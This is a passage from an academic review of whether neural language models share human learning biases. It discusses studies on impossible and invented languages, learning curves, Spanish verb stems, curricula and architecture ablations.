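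All the evidence suggested that the models learned the broad classes first. Averaged over 100 small models, the probability of words from the correct class rose before that of words from the correct group. At an early stage, one model ranked all 40 words of the fourth class above every other word, but mixed the ten permitted words with 30 that had never followed the preceding word. It had learned a rule that was too general, and later training narrowed it. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related progression, in which models learned how the parts of a structure fit together before they learned which contexts it appears in.

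Some studies of children suggest the opposite order, in which a child first learns how to use particular verbs, such as "kick", and only later forms a general rule for verbs of that kind. However, the artificial language used all its permitted combinations equally often, whereas children hear a few verbs far more than the rest. The models were also tiny, with a single layer and only four numbers to represent each word, so they may have lacked the capacity to learn the narrow groups early. Testing whether people also start with the broad classes in this language would require teaching it to them.

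The design of a test can also make success impossible. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, studied a more abstract kind of generalisation. Children learn that balls are round and blocks are square, and also that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. Cacioli trained transformers on sentences about invented objects, in which each noun always went with the same shape word but with varying colour and texture words. The models always ranked the correct shape above a wrong one for nouns they had seen, but scored 51 to 52% for new nouns.

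Cacioli concludes that the models memorised examples without learning that shape matters. But the new nouns never appeared in training, and the test sentences do not seem to have revealed the shapes of the objects they named. A child who knew that all blickets have the same shape still wouldn't know what that shape was, and would presumably also score about 50%. A better test would describe one blicket and then ask whether a second is more likely to share its shape or its colour.

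### A Spanish verb pattern

The Spanish verb "poner" (to put) has the stem "pon-" in "pones" (you put) but "pong-" in "pongo" (I put). The stem "pong-" also appears throughout the present subjunctive, which Spanish speakers use for wishes and doubts, among other things. About 7% of Spanish verbs have a special stem in just these forms. The pattern has no obvious basis in sound or meaning, so it is a good test of whether learners extend a pattern they could only have learned from the forms themselves.

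*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) compared five transformer designs with existing results from 107 Spanish speakers. The models and the speakers saw two forms of an invented verb, with stems such as "bus-" and "but-", and had to produce a third. The models' input included grammatical labels like "first person" and "singular". Two designs gave these labels position codes, as if their order mattered, and the other three gave all labels the same code.

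The designs that ignored label order did better on real verbs. When only 10% of the training verbs had the special pattern, these models produced the right stem for 68 to 75% of those verbs' forms, compared with 40% and 57% for the other two designs. The table shows how often each learner used the expected stem for invented verbs, with models trained on the same 10% mixture.

| Learner | "I" form, indicative | Subjunctive forms |
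|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Models that use label order | 47–50% | 47–50% |
| Models that ignore label order | 0–4% | 79–88% |

None of the models had the human pattern. People extended the special stem slightly more often to the "I" form than to the subjunctive, while the models that had done best on real verbs extended it almost only to the subjunctive. Comparing only overall accuracy would have hidden this difference. The models that ignored label order had the least human-like pattern, yet their accuracy of 43 to 44% was closer to people's 33% than the other models' 48 to 49%.

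Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge that the invented verbs switch between sounds in ways that no Spanish verb does. The models may therefore have failed because the sounds were unfamiliar, rather than because they had learned the wrong pattern. Other experiments also suggest that results depend on the details of the test. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) tested transformers on the same invented verbs, and its title suggests that they applied the pattern too widely. It cites an experiment in which Italian speakers had to choose between two forms, and about 60% preferred the one that followed a similar pattern in Italian. The low human rates in the table may therefore be partly due to the task.

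### Lessons in a prompt

Researchers can also describe a human experiment to a chatbot and ask it to take part. They don't need to train a model, and they can keep the instructions and examples close to the original. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) tried this with three artificial language experiments and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, both now old.

In one experiment, learners were taught nine invented nouns. Some formed their plural with "-ka", and the others each had a different irregular ending. The regular nouns appeared more often, so "-ka" was on 59% of the plurals in the lesson even when only three of the nine nouns were regular. A learner who relied on how often an ending appeared would use "-ka" for a new noun, while one who relied on how many nouns took that ending might not. The table shows how often each learner used "-ka" on new nouns.

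| Learner | Five regular nouns, four irregular | Three regular nouns, six irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 52% |
| Children | 92% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 5% |

o3-mini behaved much like the adults, who used "-ka" at a rate fairly close to its share of the plurals in the lesson. GPT-4o's use of "-ka" depended strongly on the number of regular nouns, as the children's did, but was much lower than theirs in both conditions.

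In the second experiment, learners read 24 sentences of a language in which certain marker words went with certain other words. They then judged whether new sentences were grammatical. People improved during the test, especially when the marker words were common, but neither model did. GPT-4o accepted only about 60% of the grammatical sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything. When Ma and Xu asked o3-mini to explain its answers, many of its replies described looking for exact matches with the examples. The third experiment used strings of letters and gave feedback after each answer. People and both models improved with practice and did better on the simpler of two grammars.

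These comparisons are looser than they appear. Ma and Xu replaced the pictures in the plural experiment with paragraphs of English and cut the number of letter strings from 480 to 120. They ran each model 15 times per condition in the plural and letter-string experiments. All the runs of a model share the same weights, so they are more like one person taking the test 15 times, forgetting it after each attempt, than like 15 people.

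A larger problem is that the models had already been trained on enormous amounts of text. Their weights did not change during the experiment, so any preference they showed depended on what they had learned before it. A Bayesian learner would start the prompt with its original preference between two rules, A and B, multiplied by how strongly its training text favoured one over the other. If its architecture favoured B ten to one but the text favoured A a thousand to one, it would start by favouring A a hundred to one, the opposite of its architectural bias. Transformers are not strictly Bayesian, but the same problem applies to them.

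A large model's training data includes text about plurals in many languages, and may include descriptions of the experiment itself. Developers also train chatbots to follow instructions and, in o3-mini's case, to reason before answering. Either kind of training could affect how a model responds to an invented language.

In the picture experiment, transformers with the same architecture learned to use the context or to ignore it, depending only on how repetitive their training pictures had been. Architecture also mattered, because an LSTM and a simpler network trained on the same task did not learn to use the context effectively. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield could separate the effects of architecture and training data only because they trained every network from scratch rather than prompting finished models.

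Prompting is still a reasonable way to compare the preferences that a model and an adult have acquired, since both have had long exposure to language before the task. But if both choose the same plural ending, that may be because both have already learned languages with regular plurals.

### How this evidence compares with learning curves

Tests of generalisation have a clear advantage over learning curves for comparing models with people, because people can take the same tests. Comparing two orders of the same words also avoids the vocabulary and entropy problems that affect comparisons of perplexity between languages.

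These tests are weaker in other ways. One may use only 150 phrases or 15 invented verbs, while a learning curve for an altered corpus draws on millions of tokens. The choice of items can therefore decide the result, as the 5-gram model's success with questions suggests. Agreement on a single pattern is also weak evidence of a shared bias. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld's models looked human-like on average, and only the comparison across combinations of modifiers showed that they differed from people.

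A learner's choice between two rules also doesn't show how strongly it prefers one. Suppose one learner favours a rule ten to one and another favours it a thousand to one. Both will probably apply it when the evidence fits either rule equally well. If each new example is twice as probable under the other rule, four examples are enough to reverse the first learner's preference, since 2⁴ is 16, but the second learner needs ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A learning curve can capture this difference because it records how performance changes as examples are added.

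Researchers could combine the two methods by restoring small amounts of the withheld evidence. They would teach separate groups of people the same miniature language with either no decisive examples or one, two, four and so on, and do the same with models trained from scratch. They would then measure how many examples each learner needs to give up its preferred rule. These numbers would be hard to compare directly, because the transformers in the picture experiment had thousands of times as many trials as the people. But with several pairs of rules, researchers could check whether the preferences that are hardest to overturn in people are also hardest to overturn in models.

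## What training dynamics can and cannot reveal about bias

Much of the work on altered and invented languages relies on the inference that a model is biased towards language X if it learns X sooner than language Y. Xu and colleagues, for example, found that their models learned edited text more slowly, and concluded that the models' preferences match typology. But a bias towards one rule over another is a preference the learner has at the start, and learning speed also depends on how much evidence each sentence provides and how much of that evidence the learner uses.

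### Two learners that finish together

Suppose two learners are deciding between a hierarchical rule, based on phrase structure, and a linear rule, based on word position. Every sentence they hear is twice as probable under the hierarchical rule. The biased learner gives the hierarchical rule starting odds of 1 to 9 and uses all the evidence, so each sentence doubles the odds. The slow learner starts at even odds but uses 57% of the evidence, so each sentence multiplies its odds by 2^0.57, or about 1.5.

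Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in logarithms, because multiplying odds then becomes addition:

log₂ odds after n sentences = b + r × e × n

Here b is the logarithm of the starting odds, r is the share of the evidence the learner uses, and e is the evidence in each sentence, which is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or 4.25 bits. The number of sentences needed to reach it is therefore

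n = (4.25 − b) / (r × e)

The biased learner has b = −3.17 and r = 1, which gives 7.4 sentences. The slow learner has b = 0 and r = 0.57, which gives almost exactly the same number. The table shows each learner's confidence in the hierarchical rule during learning.

| Sentences heard | Biased learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 64% | 83% |
| 6 | 88% | 91% |
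| 8 | 97% | 96% |

A researcher who recorded only when each learner reached 95% would conclude that they had the same bias. Even a learner that initially favoured the hierarchical rule by 2.4 to 1 would take 7.4 sentences to reach 95% if it used only 40% of the evidence. The same time to threshold could therefore reflect a bias against the hierarchical rule, no bias, or a bias in its favour. The difference matters because after two sentences the biased learner would still choose the linear rule, while the slow learner would choose the hierarchical one.

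The full curve does separate the two learners. Plotted as log odds, each learner's curve is a straight line whose starting height gives the bias and whose slope gives the rate of learning. But a transformer's bias can't be read from the start of its curve. Before training, its weights are random and its predictions about either rule are uninformative, so its bias appears only in how it responds to data. Researchers would have to extend the line backwards from later measurements, which requires knowing how fast the model was learning before those measurements.

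For example, suppose we first measure the biased learner after four sentences, when it is 64% confident. If it has used all the evidence so far, it must have started at odds of 1 to 9. If it used only half, because its optimiser was still warming up, it must have started at odds of 4 to 9, a much weaker bias. In a real network, the rate of learning from evidence depends on the optimiser's settings, changes during training and may differ between languages.

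### A preference that reverses by step 100

Arzt and colleagues tracked perplexity while training transformers on their 192 invented languages, and found that the preferred branching direction could depend on when they measured it. The transformers eventually did better with left-branching order. Among languages with the subject before the verb, however, right-branching versions were easier at first, by up to 28 points of perplexity. This advantage had completely reversed by step 100. Among languages with the verb before the subject, left-branching versions were easier from the first measurement.

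For the subject-first languages, an early threshold would therefore suggest the opposite bias from a late one. The models had gone through the training text about 2.6 times by step 100, so the early preference was not just a reaction to the first few sentences. However, Arzt and colleagues measured perplexity only every 50 steps, so very few measurements support this preference. The difference in loss may also be small, since a gap of 28 points at a perplexity of 1,000 is only 0.04 bits per token.

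Learning speed over all of training was a better guide. Its correlation with final perplexity was above 0.89, so the languages that the models learned quickly also tended to be the ones they learned best. This makes it less likely that the left-branching advantage depends on one choice of measure. It does not show that the advantage was there from the start, because a language that gives a model clearer evidence could be both faster to learn and easier to predict at the end.

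The reversal may occur because networks learn different things at different stages. If a model first learns which words are common and which tend to be neighbours, its early perplexity will reflect how much those facts help it predict words in each language. Relationships between distant words may matter only later. Neither stage would then be a better measure of the model's bias than the other.

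### Short sentences first

The order of training sentences can also change a model's apparent preferences. El-Naggar and colleagues compared random order with a curriculum that started with three-word sentences and moved in six stages to eight-word ones. At each stage, they mixed in a few shorter sentences so that the models would not forget them. They used 96 invented languages, with 80,000 training sentences for each, and trained every model with three random seeds.

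The table shows the transformers' average perplexity on sentences of 11 to 20 words, longer than any in training. Each row covers 16 languages.

| Word order | Random order | Shortest first |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object-verb | 102.3 | 95.1 |
| Object-subject-verb | 99.4 | 112.9 |
| Subject-verb-object | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| Object-verb-subject | 104.0 | 89.9 |
| Verb-subject-object | 107.6 | 106.2 |
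| Verb-object-subject | 97.9 | 96.2 |

Object-subject-verb languages went from third easiest to hardest, while object-verb-subject languages went from second hardest to second easiest. Across all 96 languages, the correlation between the transformers' perplexities with and without the curriculum was only 0.28 on these long sentences. For LSTMs on short sentences, it was 0.04. Changing the random seed generally altered the ranking less than changing the curriculum did.

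The curriculum also affected how well the models matched typology. On sentences of 9 or 10 words, simple recurrent networks trained in random order tended to do better with common word orders, with a correlation of 0.17. With the curriculum, the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to do worse with common orders. On the longest sentences, all three types of model still did significantly better with common word orders, even with the curriculum.

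El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that if starting with short sentences imitates childhood well, earlier experiments may have overestimated how well models match typology. Otherwise, sentence length may be too crude a way to imitate how children learn. Their design gives some support to the second interpretation, because the curriculum changed more than the order of the sentences. In the last stage, three quarters of the sentences had eight words, and training continued until the models stopped improving. The models therefore spent a long final period on a mixture unlike either the random-order training or a child's experience, since people continue to hear plenty of short sentences.

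Other training choices can have similar effects. A larger learning rate makes each batch of text change the weights more, much as a larger r in the toy case makes each sentence count for more. Jia and colleagues report that a modified optimiser helped models learn impossible languages with the architecture unchanged, so part of the difficulty must come from the training method. Engineers also developed the usual training settings for ordinary text, which may give attested languages an advantage unrelated to the architecture.

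A model's preference can also depend on the random seed. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment on questions, changing only the seed could turn a rare choice into the usual one. Repeating a run with new seeds shows whether a preference is reliable under one set of training conditions, but not whether it would persist under a different learning rate or curriculum.

### Larger models that already knew English

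Jia and colleagues compared GPT-2 with two families of larger models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They conclude that larger models learn impossible languages almost as easily as real ones, so GPT-2's difficulties may just come from its small size. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on altered English than on ordinary English. The numbers in the headings give model size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

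| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1) | Llama (1) | Llama (3) | Qwen (0.5) | Qwen (7) | Qwen (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 39.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Marker four words late | 32.9% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Reversal after a marker | 9.9% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |

For every alteration, the gap is narrower in the largest Qwen model than in GPT-2, although for the random shuffle it is wider in the largest model of each family than in the smallest. But the Llama and Qwen models had already been extensively pretrained when Jia and colleagues trained them on altered text. They had learned English vocabulary, which words tend to occur together, and what sentences are usually about. Such a model may need to learn only how the words have been rearranged, while a model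 with random weights has to learn everything from the altered text.

Model size also explains the differences within the table poorly. The smallest Qwen model has half as many parameters as the smaller Llama model and a sixth as many as the larger one, yet it has smaller gaps than both for every alteration. Among the Qwen models, the gap for fixed shuffles did not shrink between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The families differ in their pretraining text, among other things, and this may matter more than size. Their tokenisers also differ, so comparisons between the families are only approximate.

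The reported perplexities may also be too low. Even a perfect learner needs about 2.2 bits per token to predict ten different tokens in random order, but the largest Qwen model's perplexity of 3.44 on randomly shuffled text corresponds to only 1.8 bits. This would be possible if sentences were typically about seven tokens long. Otherwise, the average probably includes many tokens that are trivial to predict, such as padding added to make texts equally long. Including them would make all the percentage gaps look smaller than they are.

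Pretraining doesn't always help a model learn an unfamiliar language. In *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages* (Tosolini and Blevins, 2025), the released version of GPT-2, pretrained on English, learned the verb endings of invented languages more slowly than the same network starting from random weights. Knowledge of English is much more useful for learning Jia and colleagues' altered languages because they consist of English words.

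A fair test of the effect of size would involve training small and large networks from random weights on the same text. Luo and colleagues' experiment with neuroscience papers comes closest, and in it scrambled text remained much harder for all three sizes of GPT-2. Their largest model had far fewer than 14 billion parameters, so the gap might still narrow at larger sizes, but there is no good evidence yet that size alone removes it.

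### Judging sentences and producing them

Even a reliable difference in learning speed would not explain why a language is missing from the world, because a language that is slow to learn could still survive if its speakers eventually mastered it. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, therefore looked at what models can do with an impossible language after training on it. They criticise earlier work for relying on perplexity and the amount of data a model needs, instead of testing abilities that speakers of a language must have.

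They considered two explanations for why nobody speaks these languages. Learners might be unable to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, or unable to produce good sentences of their own. Either would provide the kind of linking hypothesis that Kallini and Potts called for, connecting a model's behaviour to the absence of a language among people.

To test the first explanation, Janarthan and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on altered versions of English and evaluated them on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Scores on the altered languages declined only gradually, and the decline depended on information locality. The models therefore kept much of their sensitivity to grammar even when the word order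 was very strange.

This result may have a parallel in people. *Language Re-generation* cites a 2020 study finding that the human brain can recover the links between words in strings that break word-order rules, as long as related words stay close together. If the parallel holds, both people and models can sometimes detect grammatical relationships despite strange word order.

The models had much more trouble producing sentences than judging them. As sentences became longer, models of impossible languages produced substantially fewer good ones. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that such languages may not exist because speakers could not pass them on. If parents cannot reliably produce a language's longer sentences, their children will hear flawed examples and may learn something different. The original rule could disappear over several generations, even though each child could judge sentences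 fairly well.

Testing production is a useful addition to learning curves, but the sharp decline may not come from a separate weakness. Small errors accumulate when a model writes a sentence one token at a time. Suppose a model of English makes a mistake at 1% of tokens and a model of an altered language makes one at 5%. The first would produce a flawless ten-token sentence 90% of the time, and the second 60%. For forty tokens, the figures would be 67% and 13%. A BLiMP item requires only one correct comparison, so the same weakness would lower the score much less.

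Some altered languages are also hard to produce for a reason that has little to do with grammar. If a language shuffles its words in a different fixed way for each sentence length, a speaker has to know how long the sentence will be before choosing the first word. GPT-2 generates words one at a time and has no separate step for planning the length. People plan ahead when they speak, but usually not to an exact number of words, so models and people could share this difficulty.

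The idea of failed transmission also needs testing over more than one generation. Much of what children hear is short, so a language might survive even if its speakers often made mistakes in long sentences. Researchers could train a second model on the first model's output, a third on the second's, and so on. If the impossible rule faded while an equally complex natural rule persisted, the case for this explanation would be much stronger. Researchers could also run the experiment with people, by having each volunteer learn a miniature language from the previous volunteer's answers.

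### Verb endings learned by heart

A model may also learn simple languages more easily for different reasons than people do. Tosolini and Blevins invented languages with 1 to 64 verb classes, each with its own endings for person and number, much like Spanish "-ar" and "-er" verbs. People tend to master transparent systems sooner. For example, children usually learn Spanish noun gender by about age three and a half, but the less predictable Dutch system takes them until about six.

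Tosolini and Blevins trained GPT-2 on between 100 and 1 million sentences, using ten languages for each number of verb classes. They checked whether the models preferred a correctly inflected verb to one with the ending for the wrong person or number. The models learned languages with fewer classes faster. After 100 sentences, models of languages with one class were right 76% of the time, while models of languages with 64 classes needed about 10,000 sentences to do as well.

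This looks like a human preference for simple systems, but with enough text the models scored at least 97.5% on verbs they had seen in training, even in languages with 64 classes, far more than most natural languages have. They did worse on new verbs, and the loss of accuracy grew with the number of classes. People, by contrast, readily add regular endings to words they have never heard.

In a second test, the models had to choose between endings from two verb classes. With a new verb they could only guess, because nothing indicated its class, so Tosolini and Blevins also tested them after giving one correct example of the verb. A learner who understood the system could identify the class from that example's ending and then choose any other ending correctly. Models trained from random weights still scored only about 50%.

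The pretrained models scored about 68% on this test when they had seen little of the new language. Tosolini and Blevins attribute this to copying, since about one test item in six used the same verb form as the example. But a model that got those items right and guessed the rest would score only 58%. Copying can explain the whole result only if more than one item in six repeated the form, so the models may also have generalised to some extent.

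The models were also slightly better at recognising the right class for familiar verbs when a language had more classes. Tosolini and Blevins suggest this is because each ending then follows fewer verbs, which makes the combinations easier to memorise. If the models preferred simplicity, they would be expected to do better with fewer classes. Tosolini and Blevins conclude that the models' human-like preferences come from memorising the training data rather than from generalising.

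That conclusion fits the class test well but is less secure for person and number, where the models did learn something about new verbs as their training text grew. Complex systems may also be learned more slowly simply because each ending appears less often. If a language has 64 sets of endings, any learner will need more text to see enough examples of each. In the toy case, this corresponds to a smaller e, the evidence per sentence, and not to a bias.

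### Does the order of learning compare better with children?

Comparing the order in which one learner acquires several patterns avoids some of these problems. In the toy case, the time to reach 95% on a pattern is (4.25 − b) / (r × e). If the learner uses the same share of the evidence, r, for two patterns, then r scales both times by the same factor and does not affect which pattern comes first. A model could therefore need a thousand times as much text as a child and still acquire patterns in the same order.

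Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, used the order of learning to compare two theories of how children acquire grammar. According to the abstraction-first theory, children soon form general categories, such as verbs of giving. According to the exemplar-first theory, they first store particular examples, such as phrases they have heard with "give", and generalise gradually.

The experiment used saved copies of GPT-2 from 450 points in its training. Jian and Manning collected sentences with verbs of giving and verbs of motion, each cut off after "to the". After "gave free burritos to the", a trained model expects a recipient, such as "public" or "family". After "goes to the", it expects a place, such as "airport". They measured how much the predictions for two verbs differed with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

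divergence(A, B) = ½ KL(A, M) + ½ KL(B, M)

A and B are the model's predictions after the two verbs, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The result is zero when the predictions are identical and increases as they become more different. The model is learning a general distinction if its predictions for verbs of giving and verbs of motion separate first, and learning about particular words if its predictions for individual verbs in the same class do.

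The difference between verbs of giving and verbs of motion emerged 50 training steps before differences between verbs within either class. For two other classes, with verbs like "speak" and "spray", differences between classes and between individual verbs emerged at the same time. Differences between individual verbs never emerged first. Differences within the classes kept growing until the end of training, so the model learned general categories early and refined its knowledge of particular verbs later. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott found a similar order in much smaller transformers.

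To check whether the training text made this order inevitable, Jian and Manning also built a simple model that only counts which words appear near each verb. In this model, differences between individual verbs appeared before clear verb classes. GPT-2's early categories therefore reflect how it learns as well as its training text. This comparison is better evidence about bias than learning speed alone, because both models used the same text.

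The 50-step lead is less certain because Jian and Manning's method for detecting classes may be more sensitive than their method for detecting individual learning. They detected classes with a statistical test that can pick up tiny but consistent differences, and individual learning from a rise in the average divergence. The finding that individual differences never came first does not depend on the exact size of the lead, although a more sensitive test for individual differences might find them earlier.

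Jian and Manning also compared when different patterns appeared. Within the first 100 training steps, the model distinguished verbs that need an object from verbs that don't. Verb classes followed, and relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to" appeared only after about 1,000 steps. The order was the same with three random seeds, and it fits theories in which children need simple structures before they can learn complex ones. Evanson, Lakretz and King found a similar order in a 2023 comparison of children and language models, but the patterns improved gradually and in parallel instead of appearing one after another.

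This match is suggestive, but Jian and Manning acknowledge that frequency could explain the order they observed. If two patterns have the same starting odds and one appears twice as often, a learner will acquire the frequent one in half the time. Even within relative clauses, the median starting point was step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". To rule out frequency, researchers would have to control how often each pattern appears in training, as Snæbjarnarson and colleagues did with artificial strings.

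Commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article by McDermott-Hinman and Feiman and by Howitt and Lidz also discuss the course of learning. Futrell and Mahowald accept that a model's development may be too different from a child's, but they regard this as a limitation of current models that researchers should investigate. They object to treating current models as the best that such research can achieve.

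If a transformer improves with training in a different way than children improve with age, that counts against it as a model of how children learn. For example, children get better at forming questions as they grow older, while the transformers in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* barely improved with more text. Such a model may be a poor guide to acquisition but still be useful for studying adult grammar.

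A model might also acquire patterns in the same order as children for different reasons. Researchers could test this by making a pattern that is learned late more frequent in a model's training text, measuring how much earlier the model learns it, and comparing the effect with that in children who hear the pattern unusually often. Recordings of families make this comparison possible for attested languages, but no children learn impossible languages, so the order of acquisition cannot settle whether people and models find the same impossible languages hard.

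## Isolating the contribution of the architecture

Researchers can change one part of a language model's design, keep the text, tokeniser and training settings the same, and train the model again. If its preference between two languages changes, the new design caused the change. Experiments with a single design can't show whether the design caused a preference, because the preference might come from any part of the training set-up. Researchers can't run the equivalent experiment on children, because they can't give a child a different brain and raise the child again on the same sentences.

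A better network may learn every language better, so researchers need to compare preferences and not overall skill. They can do this with two subtractions:

gap = loss on the altered language − loss on the original

architectural effect = gap for design A − gap for design B

Suppose design A has a loss of 3.0 on English and 3.4 on an altered version, while design B has losses of 3.5 and 3.6. A learns both languages better, but its loss rises by 0.4 on the altered version, while B's rises by only 0.1. Switching from B to A therefore adds 0.3 to the penalty for altered English. Any extra randomness in the altered text cancels out of this difference if it raises both designs' losses by the same amount.

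A small gap is ambiguous, however, because the model may have learned too little for word order to matter. For example, a model that had learned only how common each word is would have the same loss on a sentence in any order. Researchers should therefore report the losses along with the gap.

### Removing the position codes

GPT-2 adds a position code to every token, and these codes might explain why it learns some word orders more easily than others. Kallini and colleagues trained a second set of models without the codes. Such models can still detect word order. Because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, a network can learn to tell early positions from late ones by how much text comes before them. The results again supported the main findings, so GPT-2's difficulty with altered English does not depend on position codes.

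Position codes did make a difference when Kallini and colleagues tested how the models represent constituents. The test used simple classifiers trained to identify noun phrases, verb phrases and other constituents from a model's internal representations. For models with the codes, the classifiers were about equally accurate whether the training text was ordinary, reversed or partly reversed English. For models without them, the classifiers were significantly less accurate on partly reversed English until about training step 2,000. Position codes may therefore help GPT-2 represent constituents when its training text often breaks them up.

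This experiment rules out one component but does not identify the one responsible. Kallini and colleagues suspect a preference for information locality, which they attribute to the next-token prediction objective. If they are right, researchers would have to change what the network learns to predict rather than its architecture.

### Transformers against recurrent networks

Replacing a transformer with a recurrent network changes many components at once. Wang and Ma compared GPT-2 with an LSTM, training both on ordinary English, fully reversed English and a language with a counting rule for negation. In the counting language, "not" comes at the start of a sentence if the number of words is even and at the end if it is odd. They ran the comparison once with 10,000 simple computer-generated sentences and once with a corpus of 100 million words. The table shows GPT-2's final loss.

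| Language | Generated sentences | 100-million-word corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 0.83 | 2.81 |
| Counted negation | 1.63 | 2.73 |
| Full reversal | 1.81 | 3.54 |

The LSTM's results differed much less between languages on both datasets. Wang and Ma suggest that LSTMs may lack a bias that helps GPT-2 learn natural language more efficiently than impossible languages.

That conclusion is very tentative because each condition was run only once. With one dataset, GPT-2's loss on counted negation was almost twice its loss on ordinary English, but with the other it was slightly lower than on ordinary English. The runs on generated sentences may also have differed in length. Wang and Ma report when each run converged, both as a step number and as a share of training, which implies totals of about 141, 170 and 154 steps.

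GPT-2's large penalty for reversal also differs from the results of most other experiments. LSTMs are not indifferent to word order in general, since those in Someya and colleagues' experiment had trouble with shuffled text. Experiments that change fewer things, such as Kuribayashi and colleagues' comparison of models with more and less memory, are easier to interpret.

### Tuning the curves inside a transformer

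A transformer mostly multiplies and adds numbers. At certain points, it also passes numbers through a fixed curve, without which it could compute only very simple functions. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the standard curves with adjustable ones made of short straight segments.

The researchers first trained several networks together on one dataset. The networks had different random weights but shared curves, which the researchers adjusted on data they had not used for the weights. This made the curves less likely to suit only one network. They then froze the curves and trained a new network from random weights. It differed from a standard transformer only in its curves, so any difference in learning came from the design.

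The new design learned to add four-digit numbers two to three times as fast as the standard one. Its accuracy at predicting the next token in simple children's stories differed from the standard design's by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on the size of the network. Designs tuned for one algorithmic task, such as addition or copying, were often worse than the standard design on another. When Teney and colleagues took designs tuned for one kind of text or computer code and tried them on another kind, the designs differed little.

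One would expect this result if, as Chemla and Nefdt argue, engineers have selected transformers for their success with language, because a design that already suits text is hard to improve. But the experiment changed only a few curves, and other changes to the architecture might help more.

In a larger study, *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small models with an improved version of the method. They tuned two curves of 64 points each, so only 128 numbers carried over to the new network. The tuned designs outperformed the standard transformer on all seven datasets of English, code and mathematics. Curves tuned on English worked about as well as the standard ones when used for mathematics, but curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones when used for English.

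As a control, the researchers tuned curves on scrambled text, which has the same tokens but no meaningful order. These curves worked very poorly, so the successful ones must reflect how tokens combine and not just how common each token is.

Another test suggests that an architectural bias may not show up in final scores. With all weights trained, a standard four-layer network reached 86.2% accuracy on mathematics questions and a tuned one 87.0%. The researchers then froze almost all the weights at their random starting values and trained only the parts that convert tokens into numbers and back. The standard network scored 22.3% and the tuned one 39.5%, so the tuned network's advantage was about 17 points, compared with less than one point when all the weights were trained.

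Neither study compared attested languages with impossible ones, so curves tuned on English might help just as much with reversed English. Researchers could tune one set of curves on English and another on a language with counting rules, then train a new network on each language with each set. If each language were easier to learn with its own curves, the two would benefit from different architectural biases.

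### Practice with brackets before language

Researchers can also keep the architecture fixed and change the weights a network has when it starts learning language. In structural pretraining, a network first learns an artificial language with a known property and then trains on real text. This can reveal what the architecture lacks. For example, if pretraining on nested structures helps a network learn English, the architecture did not already provide all of that help.

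In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) used four artificial languages with a vocabulary of 500 tokens. The examples here are shorter than the real strings.

| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 7 3 9 1 5 2 |
| Repetition | Each block of ten random tokens appears twice in a row | 7 3 9 7 3 9 |
| Nested brackets | The last bracket to open closes first | ( [ ] ) |
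| Crossing brackets | Brackets can close in any order | ( [ ) ] |

They trained GPT-2 small on one of these languages for 5,000 steps, then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. The random language served as a control for the extra training. The distances between opening and closing brackets followed the same distribution in both bracket languages, so a preference for short distances could not explain a difference between them.

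For all three real languages, perplexity was lowest after practice with crossing brackets, followed by nested brackets, repetition and random tokens. Adding just 1% of crossing brackets to the nested language also produced a significant improvement.

This is surprising if nesting is the most important bias for learning language, as some linguists believe. Real languages also have crossing links. In Swiss German, for example, a series of nouns can come before a series of verbs, with the first noun belonging to the first verb, the second to the second, and so on. But the result may have a less linguistic explanation, which is that crossing brackets give a network more practice at searching its whole context. In the nested language, only the most recent open bracket can close, while in the crossing language any open bracket can.

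### Distilling a prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths chose their bias more precisely, by starting from a Bayesian model with an explicit prior. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Define a prior over small formal languages. Each language combines building blocks such as "one or more copies of", and languages with fewer blocks are more probable. One such language has an A, then one or more C's, then an F or a B, which gives strings like ACF and ACCB.
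2. Draw a language from this prior and generate two sets of strings from it.
3. Copy the network, train the copy on the first set and test it on the second.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a copy trained in the same way would do better on the test.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new languages, 25,000 times in all.

McCoy and Griffiths used LSTMs because the method worked less well with transformers.

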